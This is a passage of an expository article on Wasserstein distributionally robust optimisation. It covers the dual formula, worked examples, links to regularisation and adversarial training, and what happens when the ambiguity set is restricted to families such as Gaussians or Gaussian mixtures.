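# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation with a restricted family of distributions

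## Robust loss over a Wasserstein ball

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing a decision, or training a statistical model, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. Ordinary stochastic optimisation assumes one distribution and minimises the average loss under it. The robust version minimises the highest average loss under any distribution in a set, called the *ambiguity set*. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Most early ambiguity sets likewise contained every distribution with certain moments. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such sets always include some that a decent amount of data would rule out. Researchers therefore turned to neighbourhoods,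 which contain every distribution close enough to the one estimated from the data. The Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory, has become one of the most popular measures of closeness.

### Expected loss and the training sample

Write X for a random data point, θ for the parameters of a model, and ℓ(θ, X) for the loss that the model incurs on that point. The quantity that matters is the expected loss E_P[ℓ(θ, X)], where P is the true distribution of the data. Nobody observes P. What the modeller has is a sample x₁, …, x_N, and ordinary training minimises the sample average

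(1/N) · [ℓ(θ, x₁) + … + ℓ(θ, x_N)].

This average is the expected loss under the distribution that puts probability 1/N on each sample point. That distribution is the simplest choice of *nominal distribution*, written P̂, which is the centre of the Wasserstein ball. A Gaussian fitted to the sample is another choice.

Minimising the average loss on a sample gives a biased estimate of the chosen model's expected loss. Suppose two models both have a true expected loss of 1, but score 0.9 and 1.1 on a particular sample. Training picks the first and reports 0.9. If the scores swap on another sample, training picks the second and again reports 0.9. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general argument that the sample average is unbiased for any fixed model, but the minimum over models adapts to noise in the sample, so the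 reported loss tends to be lower than the chosen model's loss on new data. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting. Robust optimisation counters it by adding to each model's loss the increase that a somewhat different distribution could cause.

### The Wasserstein distance

Picture a distribution as a pile of dirt spread over the space of data points. To turn the pile P into the pile Q, somebody has to decide how much dirt goes from each place to each other place. Such a plan is a *coupling*: a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X alone has distribution P and Y alone has distribution Q. If moving a unit of mass from x to y costs ‖x − y‖², the plan costs E‖X − Y‖² in all. The Wasserstein distance of order two, W2, is the square root of the lowest cost that any coupling achieves:

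W2(P, Q)² = min over couplings of E‖X − Y‖².

Replacing the square by a power p and taking the p-th root gives the general distance Wp. The case W1 charges for plain distance.

A small example shows what the minimum does. Let P put half its mass at 0 and half at 2, and let Q put half at 1 and half at 3. One number fixes the whole coupling, namely the mass t that travels from 0 to 1, somewhere between 0 and ½. The rest of the mass at 0, which is ½ − t, must go to 3. The point 1 still needs ½ − t, which must come from 2, and the remaining t at 2 goes to 3. The squared cost is

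1·t + 9·(½ − t) + 1·(½ − t) + 1·t = 5 − 8t.

The transport cost is lowest at t = ½, where every atom moves one unit to the right and the cost is 1, so W2(P, Q) = 1. The plan with t = 0, which moves mass from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 1, has a transport cost of 5.

For two Gaussians on the line, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, there is a closed formula:

W2² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

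It follows from expanding the square. Under any coupling, E(X − Y)² = (m₁ − m₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2·Cov(X, Y), and the covariance is at most σ₁σ₂, so the right-hand side is a lower bound for any two distributions with these means and standard deviations. Gaussians reach the bound because shifting and scaling one produces the other, and under that coupling the correlation is 1. In several dimensions the bound is called the Gelbrich bound, and Kuhn and colleagues note that it is also exact for Gaussians.

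If a fraction q of the mass moves by a distance d and the rest stays where it is, the mean squared displacement is qd², so the new distribution lies within d√q of the old one. For example, shifting all of the mass by 0.5 or one per cent of it by 5 keeps the new distribution within 0.5 of the old one.

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart outcomes are, whereas the main alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares only the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show why this matters with three photographs, each summarised by its histogram of grey levels from 0 to 255. They are the true image, the copy that the decision-maker observes, which has lost some contrast, and a spoiled image too dark to make out. Measured from the observed copy,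 the divergence is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for the dark one, so any neighbourhood large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The W1 distance correctly places the true image closer, at 30.7 against 84.0 for the dark one.

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) raises another objection, which is that a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of a finite sample contains no distribution with a density. If the true distribution is continuous, the neighbourhood excludes it at any radius. A Wasserstein neighbourhood contains both discrete and continuous distributions.

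### The ball, the robust loss and the training problem

The *Wasserstein ball* of radius ρ around P̂ is the set of all distributions Q with W2(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ. The *robust loss* of a model is its largest expected loss over the ball:

L(ρ) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ, X)] : W2(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ }.

The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when one exists. Robust training minimises the robust loss over θ, so it is a min-max problem. It is usually pictured as a game in which the modeller first picks θ, then an imaginary adversary sees θ and picks the worst distribution that the radius allows.

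The robust loss is the worst-case expected loss over the ball, so it is an upper bound on the true expected loss if the ball contains the true distribution. How large the radius must be for the ball to contain the true distribution with a given probability is a separate statistical question.

The robust loss never falls as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one. At radius zero, the ball contains only P̂. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets out both facts. It also states that, for a fixed decision and the W1 distance, the robust loss is the lower envelope of a family of straight lines in the radius and is therefore concave. Each further unit of radius thus raises the loss by no more than the last. For W2, the same holds with the radius ρ replaced by the transport budget ρ².

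### The dual formula

As it stands, the robust loss looks hopeless to compute, because the search runs over all distributions in the ball, an infinite-dimensional set. What makes the subject practical is a formula that replaces this search with a search over a single number. From here on θ stays fixed and drops out of the notation. For the W2 ball the formula is

L(ρ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + E_P̂[ sup over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ‖z − X‖² ) ] }.

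X is a point drawn from the nominal distribution P̂, for instance one of the training points. The adversary may replace it by any point z, which gives the loss ℓ(z) minus a penalty of λ times the squared distance from X to z. The inner supremum is the largest penalised loss the adversary can obtain from X, and the expectation averages these values over P̂. The first term, λρ², is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. The outer infimum minimises the total over λ. If λ is too large, the adversary moves nothing and the bound is poor because λρ² is large. If λ is too small, the adversary moves mass further than the budget would permit, and the expectation is too large.

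Half of the formula takes two lines to prove. Let Q be any distribution in the ball, and take the cheapest coupling (X, Z) of P̂ with Q, so that E‖Z − X‖² ≤ ρ². Then for every λ ≥ 0

E[ℓ(Z)] = E[ℓ(Z) − λ‖Z − X‖²] + λ·E‖Z − X‖²
≤ E[ sup over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ‖z − X‖² ) ] + λρ².

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so it also bounds the expected loss under the worst Q. The bound holds for every λ, including the one that makes it tightest. This is *weak duality*. It is useful in practice on its own, because any λ, even a badly chosen one, gives a valid upper bound on the robust loss.

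The reverse inequality, *strong duality*, means that the best λ leaves no gap. The idea is to build a distribution that attains the bound. At the optimal λ, the adversary moves each point x to a destination z that maximises that point's penalised loss. If the expression in braces is smooth in λ, its derivative there is ρ² − E‖z(X) − X‖², and setting this to zero makes the mean squared distance moved exactly ρ². Both inequalities above then become equalities. If some points have two equally good destinations, the adversary can split their mass between them so that the mean squared distance is ρ². Gao and Kleywegt prove the theorem by a construction of this sort. The argument requires that each point can move to its own best destination regardless of where the others go, and that any resulting distribution is allowed as long as the mean squared distance moved is at most ρ².

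Several groups derived the result within a short time of each other, under different conditions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn worked with W1 balls around a training sample and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. They also rewrote the robust loss as a finite convex program, in many cases a linear one, which standard software can solve. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allowed any nominal distribution, very general transport costs, and data as complicated as the path of a random process. They required only that the loss be upper semicontinuous and have a finite average under P̂. Gao and Kleywegt covered every order p ≥ 1 and also allowed any nominal distribution.

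Blanchet and Murthy also explain that if the optimal multiplier λ is positive, the adversary uses the whole budget. If λ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to the points of highest loss, and a larger radius would change nothing.

### A case worked in full

Suppose the nominal distribution is the standard Gaussian N(0, 1), the loss is ℓ(x) = x², and the radius is ρ = 0.5. The nominal loss is E[X²] = 1.

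For a given λ the inner problem is to maximise z² − λ(z − x)² over z. If λ < 1 the first term wins for large z and the supremum is infinite, and at λ = 1 it is infinite for every x other than zero. So only λ > 1 is of interest. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = λx/(λ − 1), and the maximum is λx²/(λ − 1). Averaging over N(0, 1) replaces x² by 1, which leaves a function of one variable:

λρ² + λ/(λ − 1).

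Its derivative is ρ² − 1/(λ − 1)², which vanishes at λ = 1 + 1/ρ, so the robust loss is (1 + ρ)². With ρ = 0.5, the minimiser is λ = 3 and the robust loss is 3·0.25 + 3/2 = 2.25. Both λ = 2 and λ = 5 give 2.5, which is a valid upper bound by weak duality but not a tight one.

The solution also gives the worst-case distribution. At λ = 3 each point x moves to z = 1.5x, which turns N(0, 1) into N(0, 1.5²). By the Gaussian formula, the new distribution is at distance 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from the original, on the edge of the ball, and its expected loss is 1.5² = 2.25. Shifting the mean by the same distance gives N(0.5, 1), whose expected loss is 1.25. Stretching raises the loss more because it moves the points far from zero the most, and x² is steepest there.

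The triangle inequality gives a direct check without duality. The root mean square of Z is at most that of X plus that of Z − X, so it is at most 1 + 0.5. The worst distribution here is Gaussian, like the nominal one, because the loss is quadratic and the centre is Gaussian. This does not hold for most other combinations of loss and centre.

Changing the transport cost can make the robust loss infinite, as happens at every positive radius with a W1 ball and the same quadratic loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show this with an example in which all the nominal mass is at 0. Moving a fraction ρ/t of the mass a distance t has transport cost ρ and makes the expected loss (ρ/t)·t² = ρt, which grows without limit as t does. Blanchet and Murthy show more generally that if the loss grows faster than every multiple of the transport cost, the dual objective is infinite for every multiplier λ, and so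 the robust loss is infinite.

### How the ball relates to ordinary training

Robust training around a sample is the same as ordinary training when the radius is zero, and is often equivalent to a familiar method when the radius is positive.

The clearest case is a norm penalty. Let a linear model predict y from features x by θ·x, let the loss be the absolute error |y − θ·x|, and let the adversary move the features but not the labels, with a W1 ball. Moving x by a distance d changes the loss by at most ‖θ‖·d, where ‖θ‖ is the norm dual to the one that measures distance (for ordinary Euclidean distance the two are the same). In the dual formula, any price λ of at least ‖θ‖ makes every move unprofitable, while any lower price makes the profit infinite. The infimum therefore sits at λ = ‖θ‖, and the robust loss is

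average absolute error + ρ‖θ‖.

This is regularised regression, with the radius as the strength of the penalty. Kuhn and colleagues state the general result that, for any loss, the robust loss is at most the nominal loss plus ρ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope. The two are equal for a convex loss on an unbounded space with the W1 distance. Practitioners had used such penalties for decades because they worked, and this result gives one explanation of what the penalties protect against. With W2 and a small radius, a similar penalty appears to first order, with a root-mean-square gradient in place of the steepest slope.

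*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) derives the worst-case distributions that produce such a penalty when the model predicts a quantile instead of a mean. For W1, the construction depends on whether the quantile level is above or below one half. This fits the shape of the loss, which is steeper for positive errors in the first case and for negative errors in the second. For a given budget, the adversary therefore raises the expected loss most by moving probability mass toward larger errors on the steeper side.

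Another familiar method appears when p goes to infinity. The distance W∞ charges for the longest journey in the plan instead of the average one, so a ball of radius ρ lets every data point move by up to ρ and none by more. The robust loss becomes

E_P̂[ max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(X + u) ],

the average of the worst loss within reach of each point. In machine learning this is the objective of *adversarial training*, which aims to harden image classifiers against small deliberate changes to their inputs. In the worked case above, a W∞ ball of radius 0.5 lets each x move outwards by 0.5 and gives E(|X| + 0.5)² ≈ 2.05. The W2 ball gave 2.25. It is the larger set, because the adversary may save on points near zero and spend more on points far out.

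*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) applied the W2 version to neural networks, fixing the penalty λ instead of the radius. Each training step draws a data point x, uses gradient ascent on the penalised loss ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² to find a damaging replacement z, and updates the network on z instead of x. If the loss is smooth in z and λ is large enough, the quadratic penalty outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, so the penalised loss has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. The procedure took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

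The guarantee requires a large λ, which corresponds to a small radius, so it covers only modest robustness. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear and so not smooth.

### What the worst case looks like around a sample

Gao and Kleywegt show that when the nominal distribution is a training sample of N points and a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 atoms. Each training point moves to a point that maximises its own penalised loss, except that one training point may split between two destinations. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann recall that Wozabal first proved a bound of N + 3 atoms and that Owhadi and Scovel lowered it to N + 2. If the loss is concave and the data space is bounded, N atoms are enough and no point needs to split.

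A worst-case distribution can be computed by hand for a sample of four points, at 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. The loss is 1 if x is at least 3, which counts as a failure, and 0 otherwise, so the nominal failure probability is zero. With a W2 radius of 0.5, the average squared distance moved can be at most 0.25, so the total over the four points can be at most 1. Moving a point raises the failure probability only if the point reaches 3, and moving it further adds nothing, so the worst case moves the nearest point first. Moving 2.5 to 3 uses 0.25 of the total. Moving all of the mass at 2 to 3 would use a further 1, but only 0.75 remains, so three quarters of it moves. The worst-case failure probability is therefore (1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.4375. The dual formula at λ = 1 gives the same figure. Blanchet and Murthy find that, in general, the worst-case probability of an event is roughly the nominal probability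 of a suitably enlarged version of that event.

This result is an odd forecast of future data. Nearly half of the probability sits at exactly 3, the first point at which the loss switches on, while points 0 and 1 have not moved. A physical process that drifted enough to push 2.5 up to 3 would presumably have moved the neighbouring points too, and would have scattered the results on both sides of the threshold. The adversary's distribution need not follow this pattern, because the ball restricts only how far probability moves.

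A W1 ball may contain no worst-case distribution. Kuhn and colleagues show this with a nominal distribution that puts all its mass at 0 and the loss max(0, x − 1). Moving a fraction 1/n of the mass to ρn gives a distribution at W1 distance ρ from the nominal one, with expected loss ρ − 1/n once n is large enough. The expected loss approaches ρ as n grows, but no distribution in the ball attains it. A W2 ball does contain one that attains the maximum, because W2 penalises long moves more heavily. At ρ = 0.5, the worst-case distribution has one sixteenth of its mass at 2 and the rest at 0, for a robust loss of 1/16.

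*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) reports the same behaviour in capacity planning. In one of its examples, three demand scenarios have probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. In the worst case these become 0.33, 0.04 and 0.63, with the third scenario being the most damaging. The ball limits how far probability moves but does not directly limit the proportional change in any one probability, so a scenario that was very rare in the data can come to dominate the plan.

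A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that put some probability on events unlike any training point. Kuhn and colleagues count this as an advantage because the model then has to account for "black swans", which a Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample excludes. The extra caution is useful if such events could happen in the application. If they could not, the model loses accuracy on real data to guard against something impossible, and the robust loss overstates the risk.

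For images and other high-dimensional data, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, object that the few-atom worst case around a sample consists only of perturbed training points, so generating an adverse version of a point outside the sample requires solving a new problem. They start instead from a nominal distribution with a density and describe the worst case by a transport map T, which sends each x to T(x). A neural network learns T while the model trains, and can then be applied to new data. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) takes a similar view and describes the goal as outcomes that are adverse but plausible. A smooth map removes the spikes and the split atoms. However, the underlying problem still allows T to send any point anywhere, penalised only by the squared distance, and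 a short move in pixel space can easily produce an image that no camera would record.

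## What it means to restrict the ambiguity set

A short transport distance does not make a distribution plausible. A more direct remedy is to choose a family M of distributions that the modeller considers possible, and to let the adversary pick only from the members of M that lie in the ball. The *restricted robust loss* is

L_M(ρ) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(X)] : Q ∈ M and W2(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ }.

Any distribution that meets both conditions lies in the ball, so L_M(ρ) ≤ L(ρ). The two are equal if the worst distribution in the ball belongs to M. In the earlier case with P̂ = N(0, 1), the loss x² and radius 0.5, the worst distribution was N(0, 1.5²) and the robust loss was 2.25. If M contains all Gaussians, it includes this distribution, so L_M is also 2.25. If M contains only the Gaussians with variance 1, the adversary can only shift the mean, by at most 0.5, so L_M = 1.25.

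*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues, 2021) defines ambiguity sets in this way for investment risk. Its families include symmetric, unimodal and Gaussian distributions, and it treats membership of the family as domain knowledge that does not come from the data. The restriction gives a lower robust loss, but that loss is guaranteed to bound the true expected loss only if the true distribution lies in the family as well as in the ball.

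### Restricting the data points or restricting the distribution

The word *manifold* is confusing here because it can refer to a surface of data points or to a family of distributions. If the data are points in the plane that always fall on a circle, the circle is a data manifold. An adversary restricted to it can put probability mass only on the circle, but can still spread the mass evenly, split it between two opposite points or put it all on one. Similarly, an adversary restricted to a surface of realistic images could choose a distribution under which every future image is the same photograph.

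The Gaussians in the plane with invertible covariance form a five-dimensional manifold, because each is described by five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance). Each point of this manifold is an entire distribution. Every such Gaussian gives positive probability to every region of the plane, so restricting the ambiguity set to this family does not limit where a data point may fall, but it strongly limits how often points fall in one region compared with another.

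The two restrictions also differ in whether they preserve convexity. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, where the mixture (1 − t)Q₀ + tQ₁ means drawing from Q₁ with probability t and from Q₀ otherwise. The Wasserstein ball is convex because the optimal plans that transport P̂ to Q₀ and to Q₁ can be mixed in the same proportions to give a plan that transports P̂ to the mixture. The mean squared displacement of this plan is the weighted average of those of the two optimal plans, which are both at most ρ², so the mixture is also in the ball.

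The distributions on a circle also form a convex set, even though the circle is not convex, because a mixture of two distributions on the circle keeps all its mass on the circle. The same is true of any surface, so intersecting the ball with a support restriction gives a convex set. If the sample lies on the surface, the dual formula still holds, except that the inner supremum runs only over points z on the surface.

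*A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Delon and Desolneux, 2019) proves the classical result that two finite Gaussian mixtures, each written without duplicate components, are equal only if they have the same components and weights. A mixture of two different Gaussians therefore cannot equal a single Gaussian, even when the mixture has only one peak. For example, an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) has variance 2.5 and fourth moment 25.5, whereas a Gaussian with that variance has fourth moment 18.75.

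Some restrictions on the distribution preserve convexity. If two distributions satisfy a condition that fixes or bounds an expectation E_Q[f(X)], so does any mixture of them, so fixing both the mean and the second moment gives a convex set. Bounding the variance alone does not, because two point masses each have variance zero, but if they are far enough apart, their mixture can exceed the bound. Requiring unimodality preserves convexity if the location of the peak is fixed. On the line, the distributions with a single peak at 0 are exactly the mixtures of uniform distributions on intervals that start or end at 0, as Kuhn and colleagues explain in a more general form, so they form a convex set. If the peak may be anywhere, mixing two distributions with distant peaks can produce a distribution with two peaks.

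### Mixtures, the convex hull and the failure of duality

Mixing the members of a set does not raise its worst expected loss. If Q is a mixture of Q₀ and Q₁, then

E_Q[ℓ(X)] = (1 − t)·E_Q₀[ℓ(X)] + t·E_Q₁[ℓ(X)],

and a weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. The same is true for any number of components. The *convex hull* of a set consists of all such mixtures, so the expected loss has the same supremum over a set as over its convex hull.

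In principle this makes every restricted problem convex, but the hull is usually hard to describe. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2026) prove the equality for products of identical factors, with limits of mixtures included in the hull. They report that an explicit description of the hull is very difficult to find, so they work with larger sets instead.

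The argument concerns the hull of the distributions that are in both M and the ball. It is an easy mistake to take the hull of M first and then intersect it with the ball. This gives a larger set, because a mixture can lie in the ball while one of its components lies far outside. For example, N(4, 1) is at distance 4 from N(0, 1). A mixture that draws from N(4, 1) one time in a hundred, and from N(0, 1) otherwise, has a squared distance from N(0, 1) of at most 0.01·16 = 0.16, so it is within 0.4 of N(0, 1).

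The ordinary dual formula cannot handle a family such as the Gaussians. It sends each point to its own best destination, and the distribution that results is rarely Gaussian, so the formula returns L(ρ). A dual that respects the family has to penalise the distance of the whole distribution:

D_M(ρ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + sup over Q in M of ( E_Q[ℓ(X)] − λ·W2(Q, P̂)² ) }.

Weak duality still holds, so D_M(ρ) is never below L_M(ρ). Strong duality can fail because the worst-case loss over the restricted family may not be concave in the transport budget, which is ρ² here. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) proves strong duality for the unrestricted ball by applying the Legendre transform twice to the worst-case loss as a function of this budget. The first transform gives the straight lines that lie above the curve, and the second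 reconstructs a curve from those lines. The reconstructed curve matches the original only if the original is concave.

For the whole ball, the worst-case expected loss is a concave function of the radius, because a mixture of two distributions has the average of their losses and uses at most the average of their budgets. If M is not convex, the mixture may not belong to M, and the curve of restricted losses may not be concave. D_M is then the lowest concave curve on or above it.

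The gap between the restricted problem and its dual can be large. Let M contain the Gaussians with variance 1, let the nominal distribution be N(0, 1) and the radius 1, and let the loss be 1 (failure) if x is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. The worst member of M within the radius is N(1, 1), with a failure probability of 2.3 per cent. The restricted dual gives 5.8 per cent, the failure probability of a mixture that shifts by about 3.35 with a probability of 9 per cent and otherwise hardly moves. This mixture satisfies the transport budget on average but is not in M. The worst-case failure probability over the whole ball is 28 per cent. The restricted dual is a safe bound and far tighter than the unrestricted one, but it is more than twice the exact value.

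Only the adversary's problem loses its convexity. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters θ, then so is L_M, because a supremum of convex functions is convex over any set of distributions. The modeller therefore still minimises a convex function, though doing so requires solving the inner problem.

### Families that restrict nothing

Restricting the ambiguity set to a family that excludes most distributions can still leave the robust loss unchanged. The standard example is the family of finite Gaussian mixtures with any number of components. Delon and Desolneux show that this family is *dense*, meaning every distribution with a finite second moment has Gaussian mixtures arbitrarily close to it in W2 distance.

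Delon and Desolneux count a point mass as a Gaussian with zero variance, so the density result follows almost immediately. *Wasserstein Distributional Learning* (2022) proves the result on the real line using Gaussians with positive variance. The proof takes an interval wide enough that the mass outside it contributes almost nothing to the second moment, divides the interval into short pieces, and collapses the mass in each piece onto a single point, which moves the mass only a short distance. It then replaces each point mass with a very narrow Gaussian. *Gaussian mixture models in Hilbert spaces via kernel methods* (2026) extends the density result to separable Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions, so the result also holds for high-dimensional problems.

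If the loss is continuous and grows no faster than x², then L_M(ρ) = L(ρ) for every positive radius. Density alone does not quite prove this, because a Gaussian mixture close to the worst distribution may lie just outside the ball. Instead, take a distribution Q in the ball whose expected loss is nearly the largest, and replace it with (1 − t)Q + tP̂ for a small t > 0. This distribution's squared distance from P̂ is at most (1 − t)ρ², so it lies strictly inside the ball, and its expected loss is close to that of Q. Any Gaussian mixture close enough to it in W2 also lies in the ball and has nearly the same expected loss, since W2 convergence includes convergence of second moments.

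In the earlier example, with sample points at 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, the worst failure probability at radius 0.5 was 0.4375, where failure means a value of at least 3. A mixture of four narrow Gaussians centred at 0, 1, 2 and just above 3, with weights close to ¼, ¼, 1/16 and 7/16, can get arbitrarily close to this probability. Although the loss is discontinuous at 3, centring the last Gaussian slightly above 3 puts nearly all of its mass past the threshold. The approximation would fail for a loss that equals 1 at x = 3 and 0 elsewhere, because a Gaussian with positive variance gives any single value probability zero.

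Restricting the family to Gaussian mixtures has an effect only if there is a limit on how narrow the components may be or on how many there are. If every component on the line has a standard deviation of at least s, no density in the family exceeds 0.4/s, so spikes are impossible. The family also stays convex, because mixing two members gives another member. A cap of K components excludes distributions with many spikes but makes the family non-convex, because mixing two members can produce 2K components.

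### Balls that contain no member of the family

The opposite failure is an intersection with nothing in it. On the line the cheapest transport plan preserves order, so to compare a Gaussian with the four-point sample one sends its lowest quarter to 0, the next quarter to 1, and so on. The squared distance from the sample to N(m, σ²) works out as

0.155 + (m − 1.375)² + (σ − 0.876)².

The nearest Gaussian is therefore at distance √0.155 ≈ 0.39. A ball of radius 0.3 around this sample contains no Gaussian, so L_M is a supremum over the empty set, which is minus infinity by convention.

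One remedy is to enlarge the radius. At radius 0.5, the ball contains the Gaussians whose mean and standard deviation, taken as a pair, lie within √(0.25 − 0.155) ≈ 0.31 of those of the nearest Gaussian. The worst of them is about N(1.56, 1.12²), with a failure probability of 0.10, compared with 0.44 for the worst distribution in the whole ball. But more than half of the squared radius is used up in replacing four point masses with a Gaussian, which has nothing to do with any change in the data.

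The other remedy is to fit a member of the family and use it as the centre. The Gaussian with the sample's mean and standard deviation is N(1.375, 0.96²). Around this centre, the whole radius of 0.5 is available for shifting and stretching, and the worst failure probability rises to 0.17. Nguyen and colleagues likewise assume that the nominal distribution belongs to the family, so their set is never empty. With a fitted centre, the radius has to allow for errors in the fit, and a radius chosen for the raw sample no longer has the same meaning.

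An empty intersection may mean that the family is wrong, but it is weak evidence by itself, because any sample with at least two distinct values lies at a positive distance from every Gaussian, even if it was drawn from one. *Multivariate goodness-of-Fit tests based on Wasserstein distance* (2020) turns the distance between a sample and a parametric family into a test that rejects the family only if the distance is larger than sampling alone would plausibly produce.

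Restricting the support can also leave the ambiguity set empty when measurements are noisy. If every sample point lies 0.2 away from the data manifold, every distribution on the manifold is at least 0.2 from the empirical distribution in Wasserstein distance. A ball of radius less than 0.2 around the empirical distribution therefore contains no distribution on the manifold, and the modeller must either use a larger radius or centre the ball on the sample points' projections onto the manifold.

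### Divergence sets and known groups

Some widely used ambiguity sets from a different tradition are restrictions of this kind. The f-divergences generalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each averages some function f of the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P̂ assign to an outcome. Kuhn and colleagues show that if f grows faster than linearly, as it does for the Kullback–Leibler and Pearson χ² divergences, the divergence is infinite whenever Q puts mass where P̂ has none. Around a sample, the adversary can then only reweight the observed points. For the four-point sample, the worst failure probability is zero at any radius because none of the points reaches 3.

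Such a set fits the definition of a restricted ball exactly. Let M be the set of reweightings of the sample whose divergence from P̂ is within the chosen limit. No reweighting moves mass further than the greatest distance between two sample points, which is 2.5 here, so a Wasserstein ball of radius 2.5 contains all of M, and only the divergence limit restricts the set. M is convex. The severity of the restriction depends on the centre. If P̂ is a fitted Gaussian, it has mass everywhere, and the support condition rules out little apart from point masses and other distributions without a density.

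The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, is an exception. A total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move a tenth of the mass anywhere, including past the threshold, which gives a failure probability of 0.1. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature adds the support condition separately, which again limits the adversary to reweighting.

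Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, restricts the adversary to mixtures of known groups. Suppose a model will serve three hospitals with patient distributions P₁, P₂ and P₃, in unknown proportions. The ambiguity set is the convex hull of these distributions, which contains every mixture w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃, so the worst case is the hospital with the highest expected loss. If the expected losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the robust loss is 0.6. Kuhn and colleagues describe the general version, in which the components come from a parametric family that may be infinite.

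Adding a Wasserstein ball around the pooled data keeps the proportions near those observed. The order of operations matters again because a small ball may contain none of the three hospitals' individual distributions. An adversary restricted to single hospitals then has no distribution to choose, while one restricted to mixtures can always choose the pooled distribution. Modellers can also limit the mixture weights directly. Kuhn and colleagues cite work by Hanasusanto and others that places a χ² limit on the weights of a demand distribution with several peaks.

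### Intersections and outer approximations

Since the exact intersection is often intractable, many methods replace it with a larger set that is easier to search. This *outer approximation* contains every member of M in the ball, so its worst-case loss is at least L_M(ρ) and is a safe bound whenever L_M(ρ) is. The set may also contain distributions outside the family, outside the ball, or both.

Nguyen and colleagues use an outer approximation that depends only on means and covariances. It contains every member of the family whose mean and covariance are within ρ of those of P̂, measured by the formula for the W2 distance between Gaussians. This formula gives a lower bound on the true W2 distance, so the approximation includes every member of the family within W2 distance ρ of P̂. It is exact if P̂ has an invertible covariance matrix and the family consists of the stretched and shifted versions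 of P̂, as when P̂ is a fitted Gaussian and the family is all Gaussians.

The outer approximation is not exact around the raw four-point sample. The Gaussians whose mean and standard deviation are within 0.5 of the sample's have a worst failure probability of 0.17, whereas those in the ball around the sample reach only 0.10. Fitting the centre therefore gives the same set as approximating from outside in this case. If the distributions are not restricted to a family, the approximation contains every distribution with a suitable mean and standard deviation, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives a worst failure probability of 0.52. The unrestricted ball gives 0.44, so an outer approximation can be looser than no restriction.

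To rule that out, the approximating set must lie inside the ball. Kharitenko and colleagues build sets for product distributions that contain the hull they cannot describe and lie inside an ordinary Wasserstein ball.

Searching inside the family errs in the other direction, because every member of M that the search visits in the ball gives a lower bound on L_M(ρ). Gradient ascent over these members is easy to run when the family has only a few parameters, such as a mean and a variance. But if the search stops at a poor local maximum, the modeller reports too small a worst case, even when the family and the radius are both right.

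## How much a restriction tightens the robust loss

For a small radius, the robust loss increases by roughly the radius times a slope. Restricting the ball to a family of distributions can lower that slope, and the difference between the two slopes shows how much the restriction tightens the robust loss. This difference depends on the loss function as much as on the family. An adversary limited to Gaussians may do as much harm as an unrestricted one under one loss function and almost none under another.

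### The slope over the whole ball

Suppose the adversary moves each data point X by a displacement D, with E‖D‖² ≤ ρ². Moving a point x by d changes a smooth loss by about ∇ℓ(x)·d, where ∇ℓ is the gradient in the data, not in the model's parameters. If this gradient changes by at most c per unit of distance, the approximation is off by at most c‖d‖²/2. Write ‖∇ℓ‖ for the root mean square of the gradient's length under the nominal distribution. Averaging over the data and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

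E[ℓ(X + D)] ≤ E[ℓ(X)] + E[∇ℓ(X)·D] + cρ²/2
≤ E[ℓ(X)] + ρ‖∇ℓ‖ + cρ²/2.

The adversary can nearly reach this bound by moving each point along its own gradient, with D = ρ∇ℓ(X)/‖∇ℓ‖. That choice uses exactly the permitted budget and raises the expected loss by at least ρ‖∇ℓ‖ − cρ²/2. The robust loss over the whole ball is therefore

L(ρ) = nominal loss + ρ‖∇ℓ‖ + smaller terms,

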